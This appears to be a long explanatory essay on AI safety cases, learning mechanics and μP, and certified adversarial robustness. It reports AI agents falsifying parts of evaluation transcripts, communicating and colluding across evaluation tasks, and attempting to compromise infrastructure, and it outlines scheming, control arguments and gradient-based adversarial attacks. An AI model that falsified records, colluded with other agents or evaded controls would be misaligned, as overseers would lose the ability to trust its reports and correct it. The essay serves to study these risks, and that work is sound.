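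A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is what the author wants a reader to accept, such as that a lift will not fall. The evidence might be a record of tests on the lift's cables and brakes. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, it might say that the lift can fall only if the cables and brakes both fail, and that regular inspection would find wear in either. Authors usually divide a large claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. Norton's point about induction applies to the argument, since test results support a claim about future use only if some fact about the system connects the two.

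### Safety cases for AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four types of argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe:

- it is completely unable to cause one
- control measures around it are strong enough to prevent one
- it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could
- credible AI advisers, much more capable than today's systems, judge it to be safe

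The first argument is the easiest to support by testing. In 2024, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and elsewhere published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. The person making the safety case lists the ways an attack could happen, chooses test tasks to represent each, and shows that the model fails them even when testers try hard to bring out its abilities. This argument no longer works for the strongest models. OpenAI has determined that its Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability, so a safety case for them has to rely on control or trustworthiness.

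The July incident showed how a control argument can fail, and GPT-6.1 Astra's test results would have undermined an argument from trustworthiness. An argument that relies on AI advisers needs evidence that the advisers are reliable, and METR's experience with AI agents as analysts suggests that such evidence is not easy to get.

Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), a report with contributors from the UK institute, METR and Redwood, applies the same approach to systems that hide their abilities and aims. A developer could argue that the system cannot scheme, that its scheming could do no harm, or that controls would hold even if it tried to defeat them. The last argument is attractive because it does not require knowing the system's aims, but it needs testers who can attack the controls as well as the system could.

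All of these proposals concern catastrophes or harms from finished systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea earlier, during training. It says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

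The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, under which developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, check whether models recognise tests, attack their own sandboxes and keep records that agents cannot alter. The last measure is clearly justified, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and a safety case based on altered transcripts could not be trusted.

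The guidelines list safeguards and procedures that belong in a safety case, but they are not yet a safety case themselves. A developer could follow all of them without stating how likely a serious incident is or why its tests resemble the full training run. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning and would not by themselves justify releasing a model.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants an agent to prepare payments to suppliers. The agent may read invoices and draft payments, but it may not send money, contact suppliers or open other files. The company expects to give the agent 100,000 tasks next year and wants to claim that it will attempt something outside its permissions in at most 100 of them, or 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented.

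| Step | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewers can recognise an attempt to exceed the permissions | Two reviewers mark the same 500 transcripts separately and almost always agree |
| 2 | In test conditions, the agent makes such attempts in fewer than 1 task in 2,000 | None in 6,000 independent test tasks, giving a 95% upper bound of 3/6,000 |
| 3 | **Extrapolation from tests to use:** the rate in use is at most twice the rate in tests | Needs its own evidence |
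| 4 | In use, the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | Follows from steps 2 and 3 |

Any competent team can do steps 1 and 2 carefully, and step 4 is multiplication. Only step 3 makes the case doubtful. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can differ more than a hundredfold between two set-ups, so the team cannot take a factor of two for granted. OpenAI's model was safer in the product than in the test. If the difference went the other way here, the rate could be as high as 5%, or 5,000 tasks a year.

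The company could support step 3 by drawing the test tasks at random from its real work and giving the agent the same tools, instructions and time it will have in use. It should include broken and impossible tasks at least as often as they occur in practice, since these were prominent in July. It would also need evidence that the agent behaves the same way when it can tell it is being tested.

A gradual release would help more. After 3,000 independent live tasks without an attempt, the company could claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 from live use alone. It would still have to extrapolate from the first few weeks to the rest of the year, but that is a much smaller step than from tests to live use, as long as the model and the work stay the same.

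Understanding what inside the network keeps an agent within its permissions could also support the extrapolation from tests to use. Researchers could then check whether that mechanism works the same way in both, much as toxicologists compared how rats and humans process a poison. Nobody can do this reliably yet. Monitoring a model's internal activity may warn of some misbehavior, but it does not explain why the model normally behaves.

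Finally, the company can rely less on step 3 by using software outside the agent to block forbidden actions. If the software blocks 99% of them, 100 attempts would lead to about one breach, and 5,000 attempts to about 50. The software would then need its own safety case, and the 99% rate would have to hold against an agent that keeps trying.

### A sketch based on debate

In *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025), Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a much harder case, in which an agent does AI research inside a company and could sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The agent may be so capable that people cannot judge its work directly.

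OpenAI researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a training method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides who wins. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Suppose one system gives a wrong answer that depends on 1,024 steps of calculation, far more than the judge can check. Its opponent asks for the intermediate result at the halfway point and then says which half contains the mistake. After ten such rounds, only one step remains for the judge to check.

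The sketch rests on four premises:

1. **The agent has become good at the debate game.** Experiments can measure its play. Buhl and colleagues also need a guarantee that training explored enough strategies, because an agent that deliberately avoided some of them could keep bad habits that training never corrected.
2. **Good play means that the agent is mostly honest.** Theory provides part of the support, through proofs that honesty is a winning strategy in idealised versions of the game. Experiments must show that human judges are accurate enough for those proofs to be relevant. A known difficulty is that a dishonest system may give a long argument with a flaw that its opponent cannot locate.
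3. **The agent does not become much less honest in use.** The developer continues the debate training during deployment to correct any drift.
4. **The setting can tolerate some errors.** The developer has to show that a few dishonest answers would not cause a disaster.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how dishonest results are distributed across projects. Suppose 1% of results are dishonest and sabotaging a project requires three particular results to be dishonest. If dishonest results occur independently, the chance of sabotage is one in a million. If the agent is completely dishonest on one project in 100 and completely honest on the rest, the chance is one in a hundred, although the average rate of dishonesty is the same.

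The July incident is a reason for caution about the whole debate approach, which needs the two systems to oppose each other. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments meant to help the group. Those agents had not been trained as opponents, so the finding does not show that debaters would collude, but a developer would have to test for it.

The sketch is useful even though nobody can yet complete it. A better theorem about debate strengthens the second premise but not the first, and a successful training run does the reverse. Readers can therefore judge whether theory and experiment together are enough by looking for the weakest premise.

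### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger of fuel reaching a very hot pipe. Many of the people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, which discouraged them from looking for the fault and made the safety case a paperwork exercise.

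Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the safety case method itself invites bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Her criticism applies well to AI companies, because the developer usually writes the safety case, chooses the tests and loses money if the system is judged unsafe.

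Defenders of safety cases reply that a bad one does not discredit the method. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep them, but proposed calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators should consider a separate risk case alongside the developer's safety case, so that someone argues the other side. Engineers have also developed methods that require the author to list and answer the reasons each step might be wrong. In the payments example, a critic would challenge step 3 first.

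An explicit safety case can also help people recognize when evidence contradicts a safety claim. If OpenAI had written down in May that its evaluations were safe because agents could not communicate, the team that saw them communicating would have known that this refuted the claim. That would have helped only if somebody had been responsible for checking the claim and had authority to stop the evaluations.

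OpenAI's guidelines partly address Leveson's objection, since they include written dissents and approval by senior staff. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This is sensible because a developer that counts only successful breaches can conclude that an agent is well behaved when the sandbox is actually stopping its attempts.

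Independent review is the more substantial answer, but it also has problems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says it disclosed any removals that mattered to its conclusions. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its judgements about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. It now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

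## Towards a theory of how neural networks learn

In the payments example, the step from tests to real use was the hardest to support. An explanation of why an agent stays within its permissions would help, but nobody has one. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers have at least begun to understand the training that produces such systems. They call the emerging theory learning mechanics and hope it will serve AI as physics serves other kinds of engineering.

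The learning mechanics that Simon and colleagues propose would predict aggregate quantities for a typical network, such as the loss, rather than account for every weight. Classical learning theory looked for guarantees that hold even in the worst case, but neural networks learn much better than those guarantees can explain. Simon and colleagues therefore prefer an accurate prediction of the average to a rigorous but loose bound. They also want it to be clear where the theory stops applying, which matters a great deal to anyone who relies on it.

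Neural networks are unusually easy to study because researchers know the exact rule that updates the weights and can record every weight at every step. The difficulty is that billions of weights affect one another.

### Five lines of evidence

Simon and colleagues begin with simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by both. Suppose the data call for a product of s. If the weights start out small and equal, and training takes very small steps, the product u = ab follows this equation:

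du/dt = 2u(s − u)

A pattern's learned strength, u, grows slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it approaches its target, s. If u starts at 0.001, a strong pattern with s = 4 gets halfway to its target at time 1.04. A weak pattern with s = 1 has covered only 0.8% of the distance by then, and gets halfway at time 3.45. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, from certain starting points, learning in a many-layered network without nonlinear parts splits into independent equations that produce this kind of growth. The network learns strong patterns before weak ones, and learns each one quite quickly after a long delay. Ordinary networks also often learn simple patterns first.

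The second line of evidence comes from theoretical work on infinitely wide networks. Physicists derive the gas law PV = nRT for an infinite number of particles, yet it works well for the air in a room. Theorists found that infinitely wide networks behave in two ways. In a "lazy" network the internal representations barely change during training, while in a "rich" one they adapt to the data. Which happens depends on how fast the initial output weights shrink as the network gets wider.

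Third, some measurements follow simple laws. Scaling laws are the best known, but another concerns the learning rate, η. In a valley with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 15 gives a factor of −0.5, so the network overshoots but settles down, while a curvature of 25 gives −1.5, so the swings grow. The threshold is 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train a network on its whole dataset at every step, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Theorists can now explain why it stays there, with predictions that closely match experiments, but they can't yet explain well why it rises in realistic networks.

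The fourth line is that researchers can work out how some training settings should change as a network grows. The fifth is that different networks often learn similar things. For example, image generators with different designs can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. However, the choice of measure heavily affects how similar two networks' internal representations look.

The exact solutions are real theory, but they concern networks much simpler than a chatbot. Researchers are still looking for explanations of the similar representations and scaling laws found in real models. The work on training settings comes closest to joining theory and practice.

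### Why the best learning rate changes with width

A developer can try dozens of learning rates on a small model but not on one that takes months to train. With the usual way of setting up a network, the small model's best learning rate often fails on the large one. Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, is a set of rules for setting up networks so that developers can reuse the small model's learning rate.

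*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a toy network that has one input, one output and n hidden units, so its width is n. The input weights form a list U and the output weights a list V. For an input of 1, the output is U·V, the sum of the products of matching weights. The standard set-up draws the initial input weights at random with variance 1 and the initial output weights with variance 1/n, which keeps the initial output about the same size at any width.

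With a learning rate of 1, the first training step adds θU to V and θV to U. The number θ reflects how far the output is from its target. The new output is:

U·V + θ(U·U) + θ(V·V) + θ²(U·V)

U·U is a sum of n squares that average 1, so it is about n, while V·V is about 1. The change in the output therefore grows with width, and a step size that works for a narrow network makes a wide one overshoot.

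Dividing the learning rate by n prevents this, but then the input weights hardly learn in a wide network. The term with U·U, which comes from changing the output weights, falls to θ, while the term with V·V, which comes from changing the input weights, falls to θ/n.

μP gives each layer its own scale. The output weights start with variance 1/n² and have a learning rate of 1/n, while the input weights have a learning rate of n. The new output is then:

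U·V + (θ/n)(U·U) + θn(V·V) + θ²(U·V)

V·V is now about 1/n, so both middle terms are about θ at any width. With θ = 0.01, they come to:

| Set-up | Effect of output weights, n = 256 | Effect of input weights, n = 256 | Effect of output weights, n = 8,192 | Effect of input weights, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.56 | 0.01 | 81.92 | 0.01 |
| Standard, rate divided by n | 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
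| μP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Transformers need a longer list of rules, but the aim is the same. With Adam, a common training algorithm, μP divides the learning rate of the inner layers by the width and leaves the embeddings' learning rate unchanged. The rules come from the theory of infinitely wide networks, where μP is the scaling that keeps a network in the rich regime instead of the lazy one.

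### What happened when people used it

Yang and colleagues tuned a model with about 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model had a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on their tests.

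The team disclosed flaws in the comparison. The rival model used a different method of tracking word positions by mistake, and it ran at lower numerical precision. The team also didn't search for the best learning rate at 6.7 billion parameters, so the experiment could not show that the copied rate was best.

Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, ran that search. He first trained models with the standard set-up, and these were their losses at three learning rates:

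| Width | 1/1,024 | 1/256 | 1/64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.841 | 3.757 | **3.706** |
| 512 | 3.013 | **2.967** | 2.987 |
| 2,048 | **2.738** | 2.902 | 7.247 |

Each time the width grew fourfold, the best rate fell fourfold. Copying the narrowest model's best rate to the widest would have ruined the run. In a separate experiment with μP, the same base rate was best at every size:

| Parameters | 1/256 | 1/64 | 1/16 |
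|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 3.791 | **3.766** | 3.814 |
| 40 million | 3.016 | **2.983** | 3.004 |
| 600 million | 2.513 | **2.459** | 2.466 |
| 10 billion | 2.238 | **2.167** | 2.169 |

This is impressive for a prediction across a 4,000-fold increase in size, although a finer search found that the best learning rate drifted slightly. Transfer failed with some ordinary design choices, including a common form of weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. It also failed with adjustable scales in the network's normalisation layers, even though Lingle had followed μP's rule for them.

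The theory mainly covers width, and results are less consistent when other dimensions are scaled. *u-μP* (2024), which describes a refined version of the theory, reports that the best learning rate stayed constant across widths but changed with depth.

The most serious challenge to μP comes from fitting a curve to measurements. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured the best learning rate for models of up to 3 billion parameters and fitted a power law, in which the best rate falls about 14% with each doubling of model size and 22% with each doubling of data. They then trained models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and those that used the fitted rate did clearly better on exams in English and Chinese than those that used μP.

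Zhou and colleagues had to extend μP well beyond its original setting, so this result does not refute the theory. Their models send each token through only some of their parameters, and the final runs used 2.5 times as much text as the tuning runs. But developers face these same complications, and here the empirical fit worked better than the theory. The team also found little benefit in giving different parts of the network different learning rates, because the Adam optimizer was already changing them all at similar speeds.

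μP is also not fully understood. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that transfer works in networks without nonlinear parts. An October 2026 summary in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) calls this the first formal proof, years after people began using the method. Yang and colleagues had pointed out a puzzle. The small model must resemble the large one closely enough to share its best learning rate, but not so closely that the large one is pointless. Later work suggests that a few statistics of the network settle down quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings.

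μP still improves on a fitted curve in one way, because it includes a reason for a small run to represent a large one. Kaplan's advice went wrong partly because his training settings suited large models better than small ones. A theory of settings can expose that kind of mistake before anyone trains the large model.

### Why loss might follow a power law

Nobody knows why loss falls as a power law or what determines the exponent. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, and simplified versions of three of them show how those three could work.

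Suppose a network learns by covering the space of possible inputs with reference points, and its loss is proportional to the distance between them. Halving that distance takes twice as many points on a line and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. If the number of points is proportional to the number of parameters N, then loss falls as N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary.

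Suppose predicting text takes many separate skills, and the k-th most common is needed with frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). If a network has learned the n most common skills, its remaining loss is roughly proportional to n^(−a). The network may learn each skill suddenly, but the loss, averaged over thousands of skills, falls smoothly. If this is right, a falling loss mostly reflects progress on ever rarer skills, and the skills a user needs least often are learned last.

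A network seems to store more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. This is called superposition. In a layer of width m, two random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves the interference between features, and the loss might fall in proportion.

All three theories can be made to match published exponents. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 would follow from data with about 13 dimensions, or about 26 if error depends on the square of the distance. It would also follow from skills with a equal to 0.076, which is close to the pattern of word frequencies in ordinary text. If depth grows in proportion to width, superposition gives an exponent of about one third, close to the 0.34 in Hoffmann's formula. But 0.076 and 0.34 describe the same sort of model, the first fitted without a floor and the second with one, so agreement with either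 is weak evidence.

A better test would be to measure a dataset, calculate the exponent and only then train the models. According to Simon and colleagues, no existing theory can reliably predict the exponent this way across realistic settings. They cite a 2026 paper by Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues as progress, and they expect researchers to solve the problem within a decade. A solution may require more than a theory of data, since the exponent may also depend on the network's design and the training algorithm.

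### Predicting, intervening and designing

Even if researchers could calculate the exponent, they would still only be predicting loss. Biderman and colleagues want a science that covers bias, robustness and safety. They propose measuring progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property of a model before training ends, intervening when a run is going wrong, and designing training that reliably produces the properties researchers want.

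μP arguably gets as far as design for one modest property, since its rules ensure that every layer learns at a similar speed. Developers usually handle a model's conduct by correcting the finished product. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model was as biased as before.

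Biderman and colleagues consider memorisation research one of the more promising areas. A group that included Biderman predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw late in training. Its first experiments found no effect, but later ones with better methods confirmed the prediction. Researchers have also found that partly trained versions of a model are better predictors of what it will memorise than smaller, fully trained models, but they still can't predict well enough which passages a large model will memorise. A developer would want to know this before training on private records.

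Research on fairness is further behind. A developer might want an image generator's pictures of each profession to include the same share of women as the profession itself. Matching that share in the training pictures is not enough, and no known training method achieves the goal. This goal is much simpler than honesty because the developer can state it as a percentage.

Biderman and colleagues see some of the most promising work on training in interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a network. But they think most interpretability researchers still describe finished models without asking how the mechanisms developed.

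They also warn that these abilities are only signs of understanding. A developer might predict a property by fitting a curve, or find a good recipe by trying thousands, without understanding why either works. An unexplained recipe could still help establish trust if enough testing supported it, but nobody would know which changes to it were safe.

### Honesty has no formula

There is no agreed formula for honesty or obedience to instructions, as there is for loss. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that a mechanics of learning would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They point out that nobody can write down a function that tells cats from dogs in a photograph, which is why people train networks to do it.

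Predicting a model's average behavior is also not enough to show that it is trustworthy. Even if a theory perfectly predicted how often a model gives false answers, the errors might all concern drug doses, so the theory would still have to predict how they are distributed. A worst-case guarantee would solve this problem, but researchers in learning mechanics are looking for a different kind of result.

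Simon and colleagues expect interpretability to connect the mathematics of training to a model's behavior. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. Interpretability researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, that only part of the network handles it, and that few concepts are active at once. Learning mechanics could show when those assumptions hold. For instance, a developer who monitors a "deception" direction needs to know whether it still represents deception in untested situations. Without such a theory, the developer has to extrapolate from the situations already tested, just as with the tests the monitor was meant to supplement.

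Interpretability has already produced some discoveries. One is induction heads, the parts of a transformer that continue a repeated pattern. If "Ms Okafor" appeared earlier in a text, they make "Okafor" more likely after the next "Ms". They form abruptly during training, just as the model gets better at learning from examples in its prompt. Researchers have also changed the point in training at which a model developed an internal representation of grammar, and showed that a later jump in its grammatical ability depended on that representation. The toxic-persona feature behind emergent misalignment is the example most relevant to trust, since changing the feature's activity changed the model's behavior.

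Biderman and colleagues, however, report that sparse autoencoders, the method that found the toxic persona, can produce plausible features even from a network with random weights. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting points can also learn different features. A plausible label is therefore poor evidence by itself, and researchers need to predict how a model will behave on inputs unlike those they used to find the feature. Simon and colleagues call interpretability research largely qualitative and say it has split into people who want a full explanation of networks and people who mainly want useful interventions.

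Some interpretability researchers are building mathematical foundations of their own with singular learning theory, which the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed. It treats learning as Bayesian inference and gives each kind of solution a cost:

cost ≈ nL + λ ln n

The most probable solution is the one with the lowest value of nL + λ ln n, where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's loss per example, and λ measures its effective complexity. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.30 and λ = 10, and a complicated one has L = 0.25 and λ = 50. With 1,000 examples, the values are 369 for the simple solution and 595 for the complicated one, so the simple solution is more probable. With 10,000 examples, they are 3,092 and 2,961, so the complicated solution is more probable.

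This could explain why a network sometimes changes abruptly during training and might eventually help researchers predict such changes. But real training adjusts one set of weights step by step, without comparing all possible solutions, so the prediction may not apply to it. Simon and colleagues see this work as an attempt to reach the same goal with different mathematics.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is that capable people have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that neural networks' practical success is recent, so theorists have many new phenomena to explain and can test ideas quickly. Researchers from physics, mathematics and neuroscience have joined the effort, and most major sciences took decades to develop. These are good reasons to keep trying, but weak evidence that the attempt will succeed. The better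 argument is that specific predictions, such as those for μP and the curvature threshold, have already worked.

Other sceptics say that theorists understand only toy models. Simon and colleagues concede that explaining large language models will take a long time, but argue that theories of small parts are useful in the meantime. μP is evidence that such theories can cut costs. It is weaker evidence that they can make AI trustworthy, because a developer can set every learning rate correctly and still train a model that deceives its users.

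A newer objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think breakthroughs are more likely to come from scientists working with AI. They add that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand, unless they trust AI systems to oversee one another. Biderman and colleagues are more worried that automated research will produce better models without explaining them. People could still test the predictions of a theory that an AI system proposed, so the objection is stronger against people developing the theory themselves than against having one.

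Biderman and colleagues argue that the success of experiments and fixes at one scale gives limited guidance about the next. Emergent misalignment supports this argument, since the older models showed very little of it. Biderman and colleagues still accept that these methods work and that developers often need quick safeguards. Many engineers would go further and say that the methods are enough.

### Steam engines and aeroplanes

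Simon and colleagues, like LeCun, point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. LeCun used the comparison to defend building things without a theory, while they use it to suggest that a theory will follow.

This is a rather weak forecast. It is easy to list technologies that later acquired a theory, because the theory is part of what made them famous. Norton would ask what neural networks have in common with steam engines that makes the same outcome likely. The best available answer is that both show simple regularities in their aggregate behaviour.

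Steam engines also show how little we can learn about safety from an aggregate theory. According to thermodynamics, no engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − T₁/T₂ of its heat into work, where T₁ is the temperature of the surroundings and T₂ that of the steam, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 150°C and surroundings at 25°C, the limit is about 30%, whatever the engine's design. But an engineer can't use the formula to predict whether a particular boiler is about to burst, which depends on the strength of its plates, the flaws in them and whether the safety valve works.

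Flight is a more encouraging comparison. Biderman and colleagues describe how the Wright brothers measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel and compiled tables, much as AI developers now fit scaling laws. Later theory explained these forces and let engineers predict how a new design would fly before anyone risked their life in it. A theory of learning that could similarly predict how a model would behave before people relied on it would be very valuable.

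But understanding aerodynamics did not make flight-control software predictable, and Butler and Finelli found no practical way to show that such software was reliable enough. Well below the stall angle, a small change to a wing usually makes a small difference to its lift, but one wrong line can make a program fail completely. A language model's loss changes smoothly with scale, as lift does with a wing's shape. The model's behavior can be more like software, since a small amount of fine-tuning data was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

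## Proofs of safety: certified classifiers and guaranteed safe AI

Learning mechanics, if it succeeds, will predict how a typical network behaves on average. Other researchers want a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, including the worst one. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, are useful for comparing this approach with empirical iteration because researchers have spent years trying both on the same weakness.

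### Images that fool a network

In 2013 researchers reported that they could make a neural network misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. A picture changed in this way is called an adversarial example. Much of the research on these uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures in ten categories. Each picture is a list of 3,072 numbers giving the red, green and blue values of every pixel. In the standard test, an attacker may change each number by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

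A simplified classifier shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose the score for "cat" is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Random changes of 8/255 mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all push the score the same way, moving it by 0.96. The attack has about 55 times the effect of random noise of the same size, so a developer who tested the classifier only on noisy pictures would get almost no warning.

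Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker with access to the weights can compute the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each input number. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats, keeping the total change within the permitted limit.

### How attackers broke published defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year, each of which was claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, which made the weakness harder to find but did not remove it.

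Some defences first passed the picture through a filter that had no usable gradient. Because such a filter leaves the picture almost unchanged, Athalye and colleagues ran it as usual to get the network's answer, but ignored it when they computed the gradient. Other defences altered the picture at random, so the team averaged the gradient over many random versions. They broke six defences completely and one partly. Used alone, each of those six left the network with 0% to 9% accuracy under attack.

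The defenders had tested their work against attacks that their own designs happened to disable. Athalye and colleagues suggest checking an attack by letting it change a picture without limit. It should then always succeed, since it could replace a cat with a dog. If it still fails on some pictures, the attack is faulty, and its failures are not evidence that the defence works. They also point out that a defender has to rule out every method of attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

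### Adversarial training and its limit

The two defences that did not depend on spoiled gradients both used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the pictures at each training step and trains the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. The better one still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists that network at 44% under a stronger set of attacks. In April 2026 the best network on the leaderboard scored 73.71%. Iteration has therefore improved robustness considerably, although the leading entry dates from 2024. The old problem also persists, as the second-place network shows. It is a modified version of the leader that scored 75.28% under the standard attacks, but an attack tailored to the modification cut this to 73.10%.

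The leading network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). They fitted scaling laws to adversarial training, using Hoffmann's formula with extra terms for the quality of the training pictures, most of which came from image generators. They found that the previous record-holder, like Gopher, was too large and trained on too few pictures. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more pictures with the same compute, did about one percentage point better. More compute added another two points.

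They estimate that further scaling would raise accuracy under attack only to about 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their own best network used a little over 10^21 operations, so they are extrapolating to almost a billion times more compute.

A floor fitted that far from the data is suspect, as the refit of Hoffmann's formula showed. But Bartoldson and colleagues also looked for a reason why a limit should exist. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the network. If the people had classified all the other pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or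 made it look like a different one, so a network should not be expected to give the original label.

The close match with the forecast is probably partly luck, since there were only three judges and the extrapolation was so long. Some of the shortfall does come from the test's invalid pictures. Without them, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, but the gap is still large, and scaling cannot close it with any realistic amount of compute.

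Robustness to one kind of change also gives limited protection against others. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

Language models are even harder to defend, because there is no agreed equivalent of the "at most 8 out of 255" limit for changes to a sentence. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that researchers have moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, while the simpler problem they started with remains largely unsolved. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that larger pre-training runs had brought little or no improvement, but that letting OpenAI's o1 models reason for longer made them significantly harder to attack. This is useful progress, but it doesn't guarantee that the models will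 resist attacks nobody has tried.

### A certificate from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take a different approach. They turn any classifier into a new one whose answers come with a proof:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
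2. Run the original classifier on all the copies.
3. Give the most common answer.
4. Estimate p_A, the probability of the most common answer, and p_B, the probability of the runner-up. To be safe, use a low estimate for p_A and a high one for p_B.

The new classifier's answer is then the same for every picture within a distance R of the original:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier calls 90% of the noisy copies a cat and 10% a dog. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. An attacker who stays within that distance could change one number by up to 163 levels out of 255, or a thousand numbers by about 5 levels each.

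The proof works by finding the worst classifier consistent with the measured percentages. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the picture, with 90% of the cloud in the "cat" region. When an attacker shifts the picture, the whole cloud shifts with it. The shift does the most damage if the boundary of the cat region is flat and perpendicular to the shift. For 90% of the cloud to be on the cat side, this boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.64. After a shift of 0.5, 61% of the cloud is still on the cat side even in this worst case. The vote cannot tie until the shift reaches 0.64.

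The argument requires no assumptions about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. It does require sampling, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly. If the network classifies all 1,000 noisy copies as "cat", the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the probability of other answers, at 95% confidence, and R is 1.37. With 100,000 copies, again all classified as "cat", R would be 2.01. This sampling is much safer than testing a product before release, because the program draws the noise itself from the distribution the theorem requires, which avoids Steel's circle.

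### What the certificate covers and what it costs

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures for which the answer is right and provably stays the same within the stated distance:

| Distance | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
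| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
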